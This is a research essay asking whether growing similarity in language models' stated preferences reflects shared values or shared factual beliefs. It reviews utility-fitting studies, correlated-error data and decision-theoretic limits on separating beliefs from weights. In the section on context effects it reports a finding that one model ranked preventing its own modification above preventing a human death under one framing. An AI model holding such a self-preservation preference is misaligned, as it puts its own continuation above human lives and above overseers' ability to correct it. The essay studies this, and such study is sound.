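# Do similar AI models share values or only beliefs? Separating factual from evaluative agreement

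## Beliefs, weights and the preferences built from them

Large language models are computer programs that learn from a very large body of text to continue a passage, and are then trained further to answer questions. Researchers now ask them not only what is true but also what they would prefer, such as whether they would choose a 10% fall in global poverty or a national carbon tax. Models from different developers give increasingly similar answers, and Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, took this to mean that larger models adopt more similar value systems. But a preference depends both on what effects a model expects an outcome to have and on how much weight it gives each effect, and two models can share either of these without sharing the other.

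Suppose a researcher asks two models whether to lower the speed limit on rural roads or widen the roads, and both choose the lower limit. They may both expect it to prevent many deaths while adding little to journey times, so that even a model that gives journey times heavy weight would choose it. Or they may both value lives far above minutes, although one expects the lower limit to prevent thirty more deaths a year than widening would and the other expects three hundred. Both explanations may also hold at once, and the researcher would see the same pair of answers in every case.

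### Outcomes, consequences and a formula

An *outcome* is a described state of the world that a model compares with another. The main list that Mazeika and colleagues used has 500 outcomes. Their examples include receiving a kayak, an asteroid impact, and ordinary policies such as the United States implementing a national carbon tax to reduce greenhouse gas emissions or the Federal Reserve raising interest rates by 2% to combat inflation. A *consequence* is something that an outcome brings about, such as deaths avoided or jobs lost. Descriptions like the carbon tax one give a policy and its aim but little else, so the model has to fill in how far emissions would fall, what would happen to fuel prices and who would pay.

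What it supplies are its *beliefs*: the probability or amount of each consequence that it expects from an outcome, as far as its answers or internal states show it. A *weight* is how much a consequence counts, for or against, in the model's choice. *Utility* is the single number per outcome that best reproduces the model's choices. If a model chose by adding up consequences, these quantities would stand in a simple relation:

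$$U(o) = \sum_{c} b(o,c)\, w(c)$$

Here $b(o,c)$ is the amount of consequence $c$ that the model expects from outcome $o$, and $w(c)$ is the weight it gives to one unit of that consequence. The utility of the outcome is the sum of $b(o,c)\,w(c)$ over all consequences.

In an example with invented numbers, one of the two models above expects the lower speed limit to prevent 300 deaths a year and add 40 million hours to drivers' travel time. It gives a weight of +1 to each death avoided and −2 to each million hours lost, so the utility of the lower limit is 300 × 1 + 40 × (−2) = 220. It expects wider roads to prevent 100 deaths and save 10 million hours, which is the same as −10 million hours lost, so their utility is 100 × 1 + (−10) × (−2) = 120. The model picks the lower limit because its utility is higher.

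Multiplying both weights by ten changes the utilities to 2,200 and 1,200 but leaves the choice the same. Only the ratio between the weights affects the choice, here two deaths to a million hours. For the same reason, *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports its estimates of how models trade missed diagnoses against false alarms as ratios. So two models are in *evaluative agreement* when they give the same consequences the same relative weights, and in *factual agreement* when they expect the same consequences.

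The formula is a version of a much older one from decision theory, the formal study of choice, which multiplies the value of each result by the probability that the agent assigns to it and adds up the products. *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* gives the example of a fair bet that pays 100 or costs 80. Its expected utility is 100 × ½ − 80 × ½ = 10, better than the zero of not betting, so the agent should take it. The probabilities represent what the agent believes and the utilities what it desires. The psychologists Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen made a similar distinction in their theory of reasoned action, which the UNC School of Medicine summarises. They described an attitude as the strength of a belief together with an evaluation.

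Some evidence in *Utility Engineering* suggests that more capable language models choose in roughly this way. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to compare uncertain events, such as a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028, without stating any probabilities. The utility of that event was close to the average of the individual candidates' utilities, weighted by how likely the model thought each candidate was to win, and the match improved with model size. In a separate experiment, they wrote 20 small scenarios in which a starting state leads to a good or bad end with some probability. Larger models valued the starting states largely as if they mattered for the ends they led to. This pattern broke down when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making a promotion less likely. Both results suggest that the models' utilities incorporate expectations about the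 world.

Mazeika and colleagues describe an agent's utility function as its evaluative side and its model of the world as its descriptive side. That division works when each outcome is an end in itself. But a model's utility for a policy such as a carbon tax depends on what it predicts the policy would do, so the fitted utility mixes its beliefs with the weights it gives to those effects.

The sum is a simplification, in part because it treats the thousandth death avoided as worth exactly as much as the first. Mazeika and colleagues found that a logarithmic curve, which flattens as the quantity grows, closely fits models' utilities for different amounts of the same good. Replacing each amount with its logarithm corrects the formula for such cases and still keeps beliefs separate from weights.

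### What the words commit one to

"Belief" and "weight" here mean whatever predicts a model's behaviour. Using these terms does not imply that a model has inner experience, or that it believes things in the way a person does. Philosophers still dispute whether language models really have beliefs and desires, and Goldstein and Levinstein, who defend the idea against several sceptical arguments, concede that the data are not decisive.

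In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers proposes the term "quasi-belief": a system has a quasi-belief if an observer can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the belief. He admits that this is a low standard. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map of the flat meets it. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) distinguishes beliefs from desires more technically. It defines a belief as a part of an agent's state that carries information about what the agent has observed, and a desire as a part that is independent of those observations but still helps to predict what the agent does. This matches the division used here, in which new evidence should change beliefs but not weights.

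Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that attributions of quasi-beliefs to models are fragile, because a model's quasi-beliefs flip as soon as it is told to play a villain. On this view, the word describes a prediction about the present context, not a lasting state. The objection is fair against claims about a model's settled character. It is weaker against comparisons between models, provided that the researcher asks each one the same questions in the same words and treats the resulting beliefs and weights as those of a model under a given prompt.

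A high weight is also not necessarily a good one. The textbook chapter *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains that utility measures whatever an agent wants, and that measuring a desire does not imply approving of it.

### From choices to utilities

Researchers have to infer a model's utilities from its choices, usually with forced-choice questions. Mazeika and colleagues, for example, present two outcomes labelled A and B, ask "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and tell the model to answer with only the letter.

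A single answer is weak evidence of a preference, partly because models tend to favour a particular option letter. When OpenAI's GPT-4o was offered $3,000 or a car, it picked option A regardless of which was listed there. At $10,000 it chose the money in both orders, and at $1,000 it chose the car in both. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that always picking A is how the model expresses indifference when it isn't allowed to abstain (Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaned towards B). They therefore ask every question in both orders and average the answers, so that always picking the same letter counts as an even split. Across a wide range of models, utilities fitted to the averaged answers predicted unseen choices better than utilities fitted without averaging, which is good support for their interpretation.

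They also repeat each question, usually ten times, sampling a new answer from the model each time. The result for each pair is a frequency, such as the model choosing x over y in 16 of 20 tries. *Choice noise* is the variation in answers that comes from repeating the same question or swapping the order of its options.

Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so asking about each pair ten times in each of two orders would take about 2.5 million questions per model. Mazeika and colleagues instead start with a random selection of pairs, fit provisional utilities, and then ask more questions about pairs whose outcomes have similar utilities and have each appeared in few comparisons.

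To turn frequencies into utilities they use a model that goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who published it in 1927. It belongs to the family of *random utility models*, which assume that the utility of an outcome varies a little from one occasion to the next. In Thurstone's version the utility of each outcome o follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean $\mu(o)$ and variance $\sigma^2(o)$. For a pair of outcomes x and y, the two variances add up to a combined spread $s$, with $s^2 = \sigma^2(x)+\sigma^2(y)$. The model then chooses x over y with probability

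$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(x)-\mu(y)}{s}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. In words: on each occasion the two utilities land somewhere near their means, and the higher one wins. If the means are equal, the choice is a coin toss. If they differ by as much as the combined spread in the denominator, the better outcome wins about 84% of the time, and at twice that distance about 98%. A fitting program searches for the means and variances that best reproduce all the observed frequencies together, and the mean $\mu(o)$ is what researchers report as the utility of o. The closely related Bradley–Terry model does the same job with a slightly different curve.

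The fit is often good. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted 28 such sets of utilities, each for one model and one subject area, and each predicted more than 85% of the choices held back from the fitting. The paper also tested whether models worked differently when told that a sponsor would fund a high-utility or low-utility outcome if their work won a competition. It concluded that the preferences failed to become incentives. Mazeika and colleagues got a more favourable result when they asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Utilities therefore summarise how a model answers questions about preference and predict some of its other behaviour, but they may not govern everything it does.

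One number per outcome may not be enough to describe a model's preferences. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven open-weight models to make four kinds of comparison, using four wordings, both orders and random labels. Two tasks had correct answers (which city is larger, which isotope has the longer half-life) and two did not (which joke is funnier, whom a runaway car should hit). Across the models and tasks, the answers were more inconsistent than a single ranking with uniform noise can produce. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, for example, chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. A mixture of several internally consistent rankings often predicted the choices better than a single ranking did.

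It is unclear how much this threatens Thurstonian utilities. Chawla and colleagues' statistical test assumes the same noise for every item, whereas the version Mazeika and colleagues fit gives each outcome its own variance and can produce some of the same irregularities. That version cannot produce a genuine circle like the one with the athlete. But Mazeika and colleagues found that circles made up less than 1% of sampled triples in their largest models, and the seven models in the later study are fairly small. One utility per outcome is probably a decent summary for large models and a rougher one for small ones.

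### Comparing two lists of utilities

*Preference similarity* is the correlation or cosine similarity between the utilities that two models assign to the same list of outcomes. Both measures range from −1 to 1.

Cosine similarity multiplies the two utilities of each outcome, adds up the products, and divides by the lengths of the two lists:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}$$

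Pearson correlation is cosine similarity calculated after subtracting each list's average from its entries. The two measures therefore coincide when both lists are already centred, meaning that each averages zero. Otherwise they can differ greatly. If one model gives three outcomes utilities of 3, 4 and 5, and another gives them 5, 4 and 3, the models rank the outcomes in opposite order and the correlation is −1, but the cosine similarity is 46/50, or 0.92. Centring the lists gives −1, 0, 1 and 1, 0, −1, whose cosine similarity is also −1.

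Thurstone's formula contains only differences between means, so adding 100 to every utility changes no predicted choice, and the choices do not determine where zero lies. The cosine similarity between uncentred lists of utilities therefore depends partly on where the fitting program put zero. Mazeika and colleagues use cosine similarity to compare different models, and correlation to check whether one model's utilities stay the same when the language, phrasing or option labels change.

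For scale, they also had a language model answer as various American politicians. The utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, and those of the simulated Sanders and Donald Trump at 0.13. The second correlation may be above zero because a broad list contains outcomes on which almost everyone agrees.

If each utility is a sum of beliefs times weights, two lists of utilities can become more similar because the beliefs have, the weights have, or both have. Neither measure distinguishes these cases, so when preference similarity rises with capability, we can't tell from either one which part has become more alike.

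## What has been measured: models grow more alike in preferences and in factual errors

Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities over the same 500 outcomes for 23 models, 18 open-source and 5 proprietary, and calculated the cosine similarity between every pair of models' utilities. They sorted the models by their score on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from law to chemistry. The higher two models scored, the more similar their utilities tended to be. The pattern held across different classes of model, so it is probably not due only to similarity among models from the same developer.

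As a second check, they grouped each model with the four others closest to it in MMLU score and measured how far the group's utilities for each outcome spread around their average. The spread, averaged over all the outcomes, shrank as scores rose. They call the whole pattern *utility convergence*.

The models also had similar political preferences. Using a separate list of 150 US policy proposals, Mazeika and colleagues placed models and more than 30 simulated politicians and party averages on a two-dimensional map that preserves as much of the difference between their utilities as possible. The main axis ran from left to right, and the language models sat close together on it. A single model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, simulated all the politicians, so the distances between them on the map are that model's estimate of how far apart they are.

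Mazeika and colleagues suggest that models' preferences grow more alike because developers pre-train large models on overlapping collections of text. They reason by analogy that, since large models tend to represent facts in similar ways, these models may also come to represent values in similar ways. They do not test this hypothesis, and shared beliefs could also explain their data.

### What the outcome texts leave out

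The forced-choice prompt describes the two options as "observations about the state of the world". An observation is evidence about the rest of the world, so this wording encourages the model to infer what else would be true.

The outcomes on the list vary enormously in how much they leave a model to infer. "You receive $10" leaves little open. "A US federal government shutdown occurs due to budget disagreements" doesn't specify how long the shutdown lasts, which offices close or whether staff get their pay afterwards. Another outcome grants citizenship in Japan to "a selection of AIs" without specifying whether these systems could then vote, own property or refuse to be switched off. One policy proposal would abolish the federal death penalty and give states incentives to follow. People who argue about it disagree about deterrence, cost and wrongful executions as well as about whether the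 state may kill.

Some outcomes are also odd because a language model can't use what it receives. Its utility for receiving a kayak, for example, depends on whether it evaluates selling the kayak, giving it away or using it as a person who enjoys kayaking would.

The convergence result measures similarity over the whole list of outcomes, so it doesn't show whether models agree more on outcomes that leave a lot to infer or on those that leave little. If shared beliefs explained most of the convergence, similarity should rise fastest with capability on outcomes like the shutdown, where better-informed models could settle on the same forecast.

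### The ruler measures knowledge

MMLU is a test of factual knowledge, which makes it an awkward yardstick for a claim about values. If one model answers a fraction $a$ of the questions correctly and another a fraction $b$, the fraction that both answer correctly is at least

$$a + b - 1$$

Two models that each score 90% must both be right on at least 80% of the questions, while two that each score 60% need only both be right on 20%. If their mistakes were independent, the figures would be 81% and 36%. So when Mazeika and colleagues sort models by MMLU score, they also sort pairs of models by how much knowledge the two must share, at least on this exam. A rise in preference similarity with MMLU score could therefore mean either that values converge as capability grows or that knowledge converges and preferences follow.

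Choice noise complicates the picture further. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models give more decisive answers and that utilities fit those answers better. Measurement error pulls a correlation towards zero, by an amount that psychologists have long known how to calculate:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{k_1 k_2}$$

Here $k_1$ and $k_2$ are the reliabilities of the two lists, meaning the share of the variation in each that a repeat measurement would reproduce. Suppose two small models have identical preferences but reliabilities of 0.5. Their observed correlation would be 0.5. Two large models with the same preferences and reliabilities of 0.95 would correlate at 0.95. The large models would appear much more alike than the small ones, although neither their beliefs nor their weights were more alike.

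Repeating the questions reduces this error but can't remove it. A model that nearly always picks option A produces an even split on nearly every pair of options, and more samples won't show what it prefers. Dividing the similarity of each pair of models by how well the two models agree with themselves would show how much of the trend remains without the noise. I guess that most of it would remain among large models and less among small ones, but the published trend mixes the two.

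### Later measurements

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, report the most striking agreement. They collected 3,000 Reddit posts asking for advice about work, money, study, relationships or ethics. For each post, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 each wrote ten possible actions, one for each of the ten basic values in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as benevolence, security, achievement and tradition. The researchers divided these twenty actions into five questions with four options each, so that no question offered the same value twice. They put the 15,000 questions to ten models, five from US companies and five from Chinese ones, though xAI's Grok-4 answered only a tenth of them because it was slow and expensive. Every pair of models correlated at 0.99 to 1.00.

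For each model, Huang and colleagues counted how often it picked the action for each value, turned the counts into shares, and subtracted the 10% that random picking would give. The correlation compares two models' lists of these ten numbers, so it does not mean that the models gave the same answer to 99% of the dilemmas.

A short profile can hide a lot of disagreement. Suppose two dilemmas each offer a benevolent action and a cautious one. One model picks the benevolent action in the first and the cautious one in the second, and another model does the reverse. Their profiles are identical, although they disagree on both dilemmas. The share of questions on which two models pick the same action would be a much stricter test.

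Some of the variation between people in this comparison is noise, though it is hard to say how much. Among the 47 US participants whom Huang and colleagues kept in their analysis, correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. But each person answered only about 107 scenarios, so the share for any one value rests on about eleven choices and would vary by roughly three percentage points by chance. For a model that answers 15,000 questions, the same calculation gives about a quarter of a point. When a scenario came back later with its options reordered, participants repeated their earlier answer 69.4% of the time. Averaging over people largely cancelled this noise, and the average human profile correlated with the average model profile at 0.99. So the models resemble one another partly because each reproduces the ranking that people produce on average.

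The same ten models looked less alike on a 40-item questionnaire about their values. Most pairs still correlated above 0.85, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged only 0.70 with the others. The models' questionnaire profiles and their scenario profiles correlated at 0.32 (0.41 for people), so what the models have in common when they give advice isn't closely tied to how they describe themselves.

Advice also depends on beliefs. Someone who tells a poster to talk to a difficult manager before resigning may care about loyalty, or may expect the talk to work. Models trained on the same career advice will tend to expect the same actions to succeed, and the benevolent option may often sound most likely to work. The design labels each action with a value but does not record what the model thought the action would achieve.

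In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models from ten providers, ranging from Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B to OpenAI's GPT 5.4, and required them to carry out what they chose. In one experiment, a model picked which of two questions to answer and then answered it. The researchers took 180 questions from Quora, in nine categories such as troubleshooting and relationship advice, and created 20 more by working backwards from what models write when they can write anything. In another experiment, a model picked one of two professional tasks from OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, which covers nine sectors of the economy, and started work on it.

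Wang and colleagues converted the choices into scores and compared models by rank correlation, which looks only at the order in which two models put the items:

| What the models ranked | Number of items | Median rank correlation between two models |
|---|---|---|
| Categories of question | 10 | 0.79 |
| Single questions | 200 | 0.63 |
| Job sectors | 9 | 0.53 |
| Single job tasks | 180 | 0.46 |

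Models agree more on categories than on the items within them, as expected, since averaging cancels out noise and disagreement on single items. The item-level figures probably understate the real agreement. Each model compared each question with only nine others and each task with only eight, so an item's score rests on very few choices. Some models also had a strong position bias. On the job tasks, Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first option by odds of about 257 to 1, so few of its choices depended on the tasks.

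Even so, agreement seems to depend heavily on what the models are comparing, given the gap between 0.79 and 0.53. On job sectors, several pairs of models had correlations near zero or slightly negative. The 20 models range from small 2024 models, such as Llama 3.1 8B, to much more capable recent ones, such as GPT 5.4, so some of the disagreement may be between weak and strong models.

Weaker models tended to resemble other weaker models on the job tasks, and stronger models other stronger ones. This differs from the pattern that Mazeika and colleagues found, and noise can't easily explain it, since models with noisy preferences shouldn't resemble any others. Wang and colleagues suggest that developers train strong and weak models in different ways, or that some preferences appear only in more capable models. Beliefs could also explain the resemblance, since a model's ranking of tasks may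 reflect how well it expects to do them, and weak models may expect to fail at the same ones.

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the largest claim about clustering, that larger, more capable models cluster around a narrow core of values while smaller open models are more scattered. The study gave 106 models 242 questions from the World Values Survey, which researchers use to compare attitudes across countries. It asked each question against 625 backgrounds that varied in features such as economic conditions and social hierarchy, then converted the answers into positions on Schwartz's ten values.

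Their own figures support this only in part. They list the distance between each of 22 representative models and the average human respondent. These distances run from 0.536 (ByteDance's Doubao 1.5) to 1.505 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) for the closed commercial models, and from 0.410 to 1.146 for the smaller open models. Two models must be at least as far apart as the difference between their distances from the average respondent. Doubao and Gemini are therefore at least 0.97 apart, nearly twice the 0.527 that Zhang and colleagues report as the average distance between humans. The same reasoning guarantees a gap of only 0.74 between the open models nearest to and farthest from the average respondent.

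One finding does support the claim. Nine of the twelve closed models lie closest to the same human type, a group that scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction, while only one of the ten open models does. But six of those nine are OpenAI models, which probably share much of their training. Zhang and colleagues also describe successive generations of a model family as growing denser, by which they mean that one model's answers vary less across backgrounds. This can happen without the model moving any closer to its competitors.

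### Where the models come apart

In most of these studies, models answer a bare question. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, also placed the question inside a task. They had five models compare every pair of 50 outcomes about human lives, money, animals, AI agency, world events and the model's own fate. The models compared each pair 20 times in each of five contexts: the bare question, a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a video-blog script. They could reason for up to 768 tokens (word fragments) before choosing.

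The overall ranking of outcomes was similar across contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96 between any two. Rankings within categories varied more, and 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. For outcomes about human lives, the average correlation was 0.88, and the lowest for Alibaba's Qwen3 was 0.42. Under the school-essay framing, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing its own modification above preventing one death in six of seven world regions, but it did so in none when given the bare question.

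The trade-offs between outcomes also changed. Trhlik and colleagues set the utility of "no change" to zero to make ratios between utilities meaningful, then compared those ratios across contexts. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio was 2.47 times the smallest. Ratios become unstable when an outcome's utility is close to zero, which helps explain some very large shifts at the extremes, but this probably doesn't affect the median much.

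This evidence compares each model with itself, so it bears on convergence only indirectly. If a model's utilities change with the task, it has no single set of utilities for another model to match. But if contexts push all models in the same direction, their utilities can change a great deal while the models stay just as alike. There are signs of this in a second experiment, where Trhlik and colleagues asked models which of two countries has, for example, better "vibes" or a more interesting culture. All five models shifted towards poorer countries when writing a video blog and towards richer ones when answering the bare question.

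The 0.96 affects how to interpret convergence, because a list that runs from nuclear war to a cure for Alzheimer's disease will produce a high correlation between almost any two sensible rankings. The extremes dominate the correlation, so disagreement about how to value lives in different regions, or how to weigh money against animals, barely changes it. Mazeika and colleagues used 500 outcomes that also vary widely, from an asteroid impact to a kayak.

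Context also affected factual answers. Two of the country questions, which country has the higher life expectancy and which is more democratic, had answers that one can look up or at least estimate from published indices. Context made a significant difference in 31% of the comparisons for these two questions, compared with 40% for the subjective ones. A change in a model's preferences between contexts therefore needn't be a change in its weights.

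The clearest case of models differing comes from everyday tasks. In *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks*, Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues (2025) had six models complete 30 tasks, such as working out a restaurant bill, 100 times each. The models differed significantly on 27 of the 30, and often two versions from the same family differed. GPT-3.5 regularly tipped less than 10%, while Gemini tipped nearly 20%. When dividing pupils into study groups using their test scores, GPT-4o often spread the strongest pupils across groups, while the other five models grouped pupils by apparent ability.

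The researchers collected most of these data in August and September 2024, from models that their developers have since replaced, so the result is weak evidence of how much today's models differ. With 100 runs per model, a statistical test will also detect fairly small differences. More importantly, differences in behaviour, like similarities, can come from either values or beliefs. GPT-4o may have cared more about equality than the other five models did, or it may have expected weaker pupils to learn more in mixed groups. A low tip may reflect stinginess, ignorance of American custom or bad arithmetic.

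Models seem to differ more when they have more freedom. When Wang and colleagues let their 20 models write about anything, another model labelled 336 of the 400 essays "contemplative", and memory and attention were the most common themes. When they gave the models a computer terminal and web access and told them to do whatever they liked, the models chose different activities. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro drew mathematical pictures, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news.

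### Shared mistakes about facts

If models are converging on the same beliefs, they should share errors as well as correct answers. Shared correct answers are weak evidence of convergence, because two models can reach the truth independently. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) therefore measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

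The data came from two public leaderboards that draw their questions from MMLU, the exam used to rank models in the utility convergence study. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong options. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options, and the figure was 60%, compared with 33% for guessing. Every pair of models on the first leaderboard and 97.5% of pairs on the second agreed more often than guessing would predict when both models were wrong.

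When two models both answer a question wrong, they are more likely to give the same wrong answer if they are more accurate overall. Kim and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts this agreement from the accuracy of each model and whether the two share a developer. On HELM, it predicts that two models of average accuracy from different developers give the same wrong answer to about 60% of the questions they both get wrong. If both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the prediction rises to about 74%. Sharing a developer adds only about two percentage points on HELM. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, it adds about seven, and sharing a base architecture adds about eight.

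Some of the agreement probably comes from shared ancestry that nobody has disclosed. On the questions that both got wrong, about a fifth of the exam, Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, a model from the company Writer, chose the same answer 99.87% of the time. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between the two.

Random guessing is also a weak baseline for agreement. People who write exam questions try to make some wrong options tempting, so two models that reason independently could easily choose the same one. The answer key may also contain mistakes. Suppose 20 answers in the key to a 1,000-question exam are wrong. The key could then account for at most 20 of the 300 errors of a model that scores 70%, but up to 20 of the 50 errors of a model that scores 95%. Accurate models would be marked wrong together on these 20 questions for giving the correct answer, so part of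 the rise in agreement as accuracy increases could reflect shared knowledge of the truth.

This second objection matters less than it seems to for explaining why models have similar preferences. Two models agree factually when their beliefs match, whether or not those beliefs are correct. If accurate models agree on mislabelled questions because both answer correctly, their beliefs are still more alike than those of weak models.

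Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés matched 30 job descriptions, and rated 450 of the 1,800 combinations by hand. They then correlated the models' deviations from the human ratings. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation was about 0.65, and again it was higher for more accurate models. These deviations are less clearly factual errors. Rating a candidate involves judging both what the person can do and how much experience should count relative to education, so two models could deviate from the human raters in the same direction because they weigh experience and education similarly.

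Forecasts would be closer to the beliefs that preferences depend on, because they concern things that have not happened yet. Comparing models' forecasts would require human forecasters as a baseline, since all sensible forecasters err in the same direction when something improbable happens.

The results on shared errors all concern questions with a checkable answer, or at least a human rating to compare against, and most outcomes in a preference list have neither. Two models may choose the same wrong answer about contract law and still disagree about what a two-point rise in interest rates would do to employment. They may also agree more closely about the rate rise than about contract law, if both learned the same textbook account of its effects.

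These studies also did not compare the same models' beliefs and preferences about the same outcomes. Kim and colleagues did not ask their models what they would prefer, and Mazeika and colleagues examined what their models expected an outcome to lead to only in their experiments with lotteries and chains of events. Neither dataset can therefore show whether two models that both dislike a government shutdown also expect it to close the same number of offices or cause the same loss of income.

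## Why choices alone cannot separate beliefs from weights

Asking models more preference questions would not fill this gap, because many combinations of beliefs and weights lead to the same answers. Economists and statisticians faced this problem long before language models existed, when they tried to infer people's beliefs and desires from their choices.

### Two models that always decide alike

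Suppose a model has to decide whether to treat a patient who may have a serious infection. It can make two kinds of mistake: a false alarm, which means treating a healthy patient, and a miss, which means sending an ill one home. If $p$ is the probability of illness, treating has an expected cost of $1-p$ times the cost of a false alarm, and not treating has an expected cost of $p$ times the cost of a miss. Treating is the better choice when

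$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{miss}}}$$

The left side is the *odds* of illness. A probability of 20%, for example, is odds of 1 to 4, or ¼.

Model B counts a miss as four times as bad as a false alarm, so it treats when the odds exceed 1/4, a probability of 20%. Model A counts a miss as 24 times as bad, so it treats when the odds exceed 1/24, a probability of 4%. But A also thinks illness less likely than B does, and its odds are one sixth of B's for every patient. With invented numbers:

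| Patient | Probability of illness, model B | Probability of illness, model A | Decision of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 20% | Treat |
| 2 | 25% | 5.3% | Treat |
| 3 | 10% | 1.8% | Send home |

For A, both sides of the inequality are one sixth of their values for B, so the two models make the same decision for these patients and for any others. Testing them on more cases would not reveal that they disagree about both the illness and how bad it is to miss it.

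An ordinary disagreement about how common the illness is could produce this constant factor of six. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of illness after examining a patient equal the odds beforehand multiplied by a factor for how strongly the symptoms point to illness. If two models interpret every symptom the same way but start from odds that differ sixfold, their final odds will also differ sixfold for every patient.

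Adding a third option does not necessarily help. Yamin and colleagues, who estimate such cost ratios from medical decisions, also let the models defer. Suppose B's costs are 2 for a false alarm, 8 for a miss and 1 for deferring. B then treats above a probability of 50%, sends the patient home below 12.5% and defers in between. If A's costs are 7, 258 and 6, it treats above 14.3%, sends the patient home below 2.3% and defers in between. Since A's odds for each patient are one sixth of B's, the two models again make the same decision for every patient.

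Noise in a model's choices gives a researcher a little more evidence. Yamin and colleagues assume that a model chooses more consistently as the gap in expected cost between its options widens, and that this relation is the same in every case. If a false alarm has a cost of 1, the gap for patient 1 in the table is 4 for A and 2 for B, while the gap for patient 3 is about 0.5 for both. In principle, a researcher could therefore tell the two models apart by repeating the questions. But this evidence would depend entirely on the assumption about noise, and a language model's answers also vary for unrelated reasons, such as the order of the options.

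### Only the product matters

The same thing happens in any decision under uncertainty. Decision theorists call each way the world might turn out a *state*. If $P(s)$ is the probability an agent gives to state $s$, and $u(a,s)$ is how good it finds action $a$ in that state, the expected utility of the action is

$$EU(a) = \sum_s P(s)\,u(a,s) = \sum_s \big[k(s)\,P(s)\big]\left[\frac{u(a,s)}{k(s)}\right]$$

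where $k(s)$ can be any positive number for each state. Halving the probability of a flood and doubling the importance of everything that happens in a flood leaves the sum unchanged. The new probabilities may not add up to one, but correcting this multiplies the expected utility of every action by the same number, which doesn't affect any choice. So choices determine only the product of a state's probability and the utility scale in that state.

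The utility formula in the first section has the same weakness. A model that expects every policy to prevent half as many deaths as another model does, but gives each death twice the weight, assigns the same utilities. The utilities also stay the same if the expected effect and its weight both change sign. One model may favour a building regulation because it expects the regulation to raise house prices and wants them higher, while another favours it because it expects the regulation to lower prices and wants them lower.

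These examples work because the two models' beliefs differ by the same factor for every policy. If one model expected fewer deaths avoided only from road policies, and both had fixed weights, their utilities would diverge somewhere on a varied list of outcomes. That divergence helps separate beliefs from weights only when the researcher has some independent information about the beliefs. If a model could expect anything from each outcome, any set of utilities would be compatible with any weights that are not all zero, because some set of expected amounts would always produce those utilities.

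### A prize that is worth the same in every state

Leonard Savage, an American statistician, showed in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) that a person's preferences do determine both a utility function and a single set of probabilities if they satisfy certain conditions. Mongin (2015) explains in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* that the utilities are fixed except for the choice of zero and unit, and the probabilities are fixed completely.

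Savage infers beliefs from bets. If someone chooses to receive £100 if it rains tomorrow rather than £100 if it stays dry, he infers that she thinks rain more likely. The inference is valid only if £100 is worth as much to her on a wet day as on a dry one. His conditions ensure something close to this by requiring that she rank prizes the same way in every state and prefer to bet on the same event whatever the prize. He then represents her preferences with a utility for each prize that does not depend on the state, which removes the free factor $k(s)$.

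Tastes often do depend on the state. A patient offered a choice between £100 if he survives an operation and £100 if he dies will probably choose the first, even if he thinks he is more likely to die, because the money is no use to him if he is dead. Economists call such preferences *state-dependent*.

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1990) raised a more troubling objection in *State-Dependent Utilities*: even preferences that satisfy all the conditions don't show which prize has constant value. Their argument uses two currencies, and the numbers here are simplified. Suppose a woman thinks a dollar is equally likely to buy 100 yen or 300 yen tomorrow, and a dollar is worth the same to her either way. She is therefore indifferent between winning ¥100 if the rate is 100 and winning ¥300 if the rate is 300, since each prize would be worth one dollar. A researcher who pays her in yen, and assumes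 that a yen is worth the same to her at both rates, will conclude that she thinks the first rate is three times as likely as the second. A researcher who pays her in dollars, and makes the same assumption about dollars, will conclude that she thinks the rates are equally likely. Both analyses fit all her choices, so her choices can't show which currency has constant value to her.

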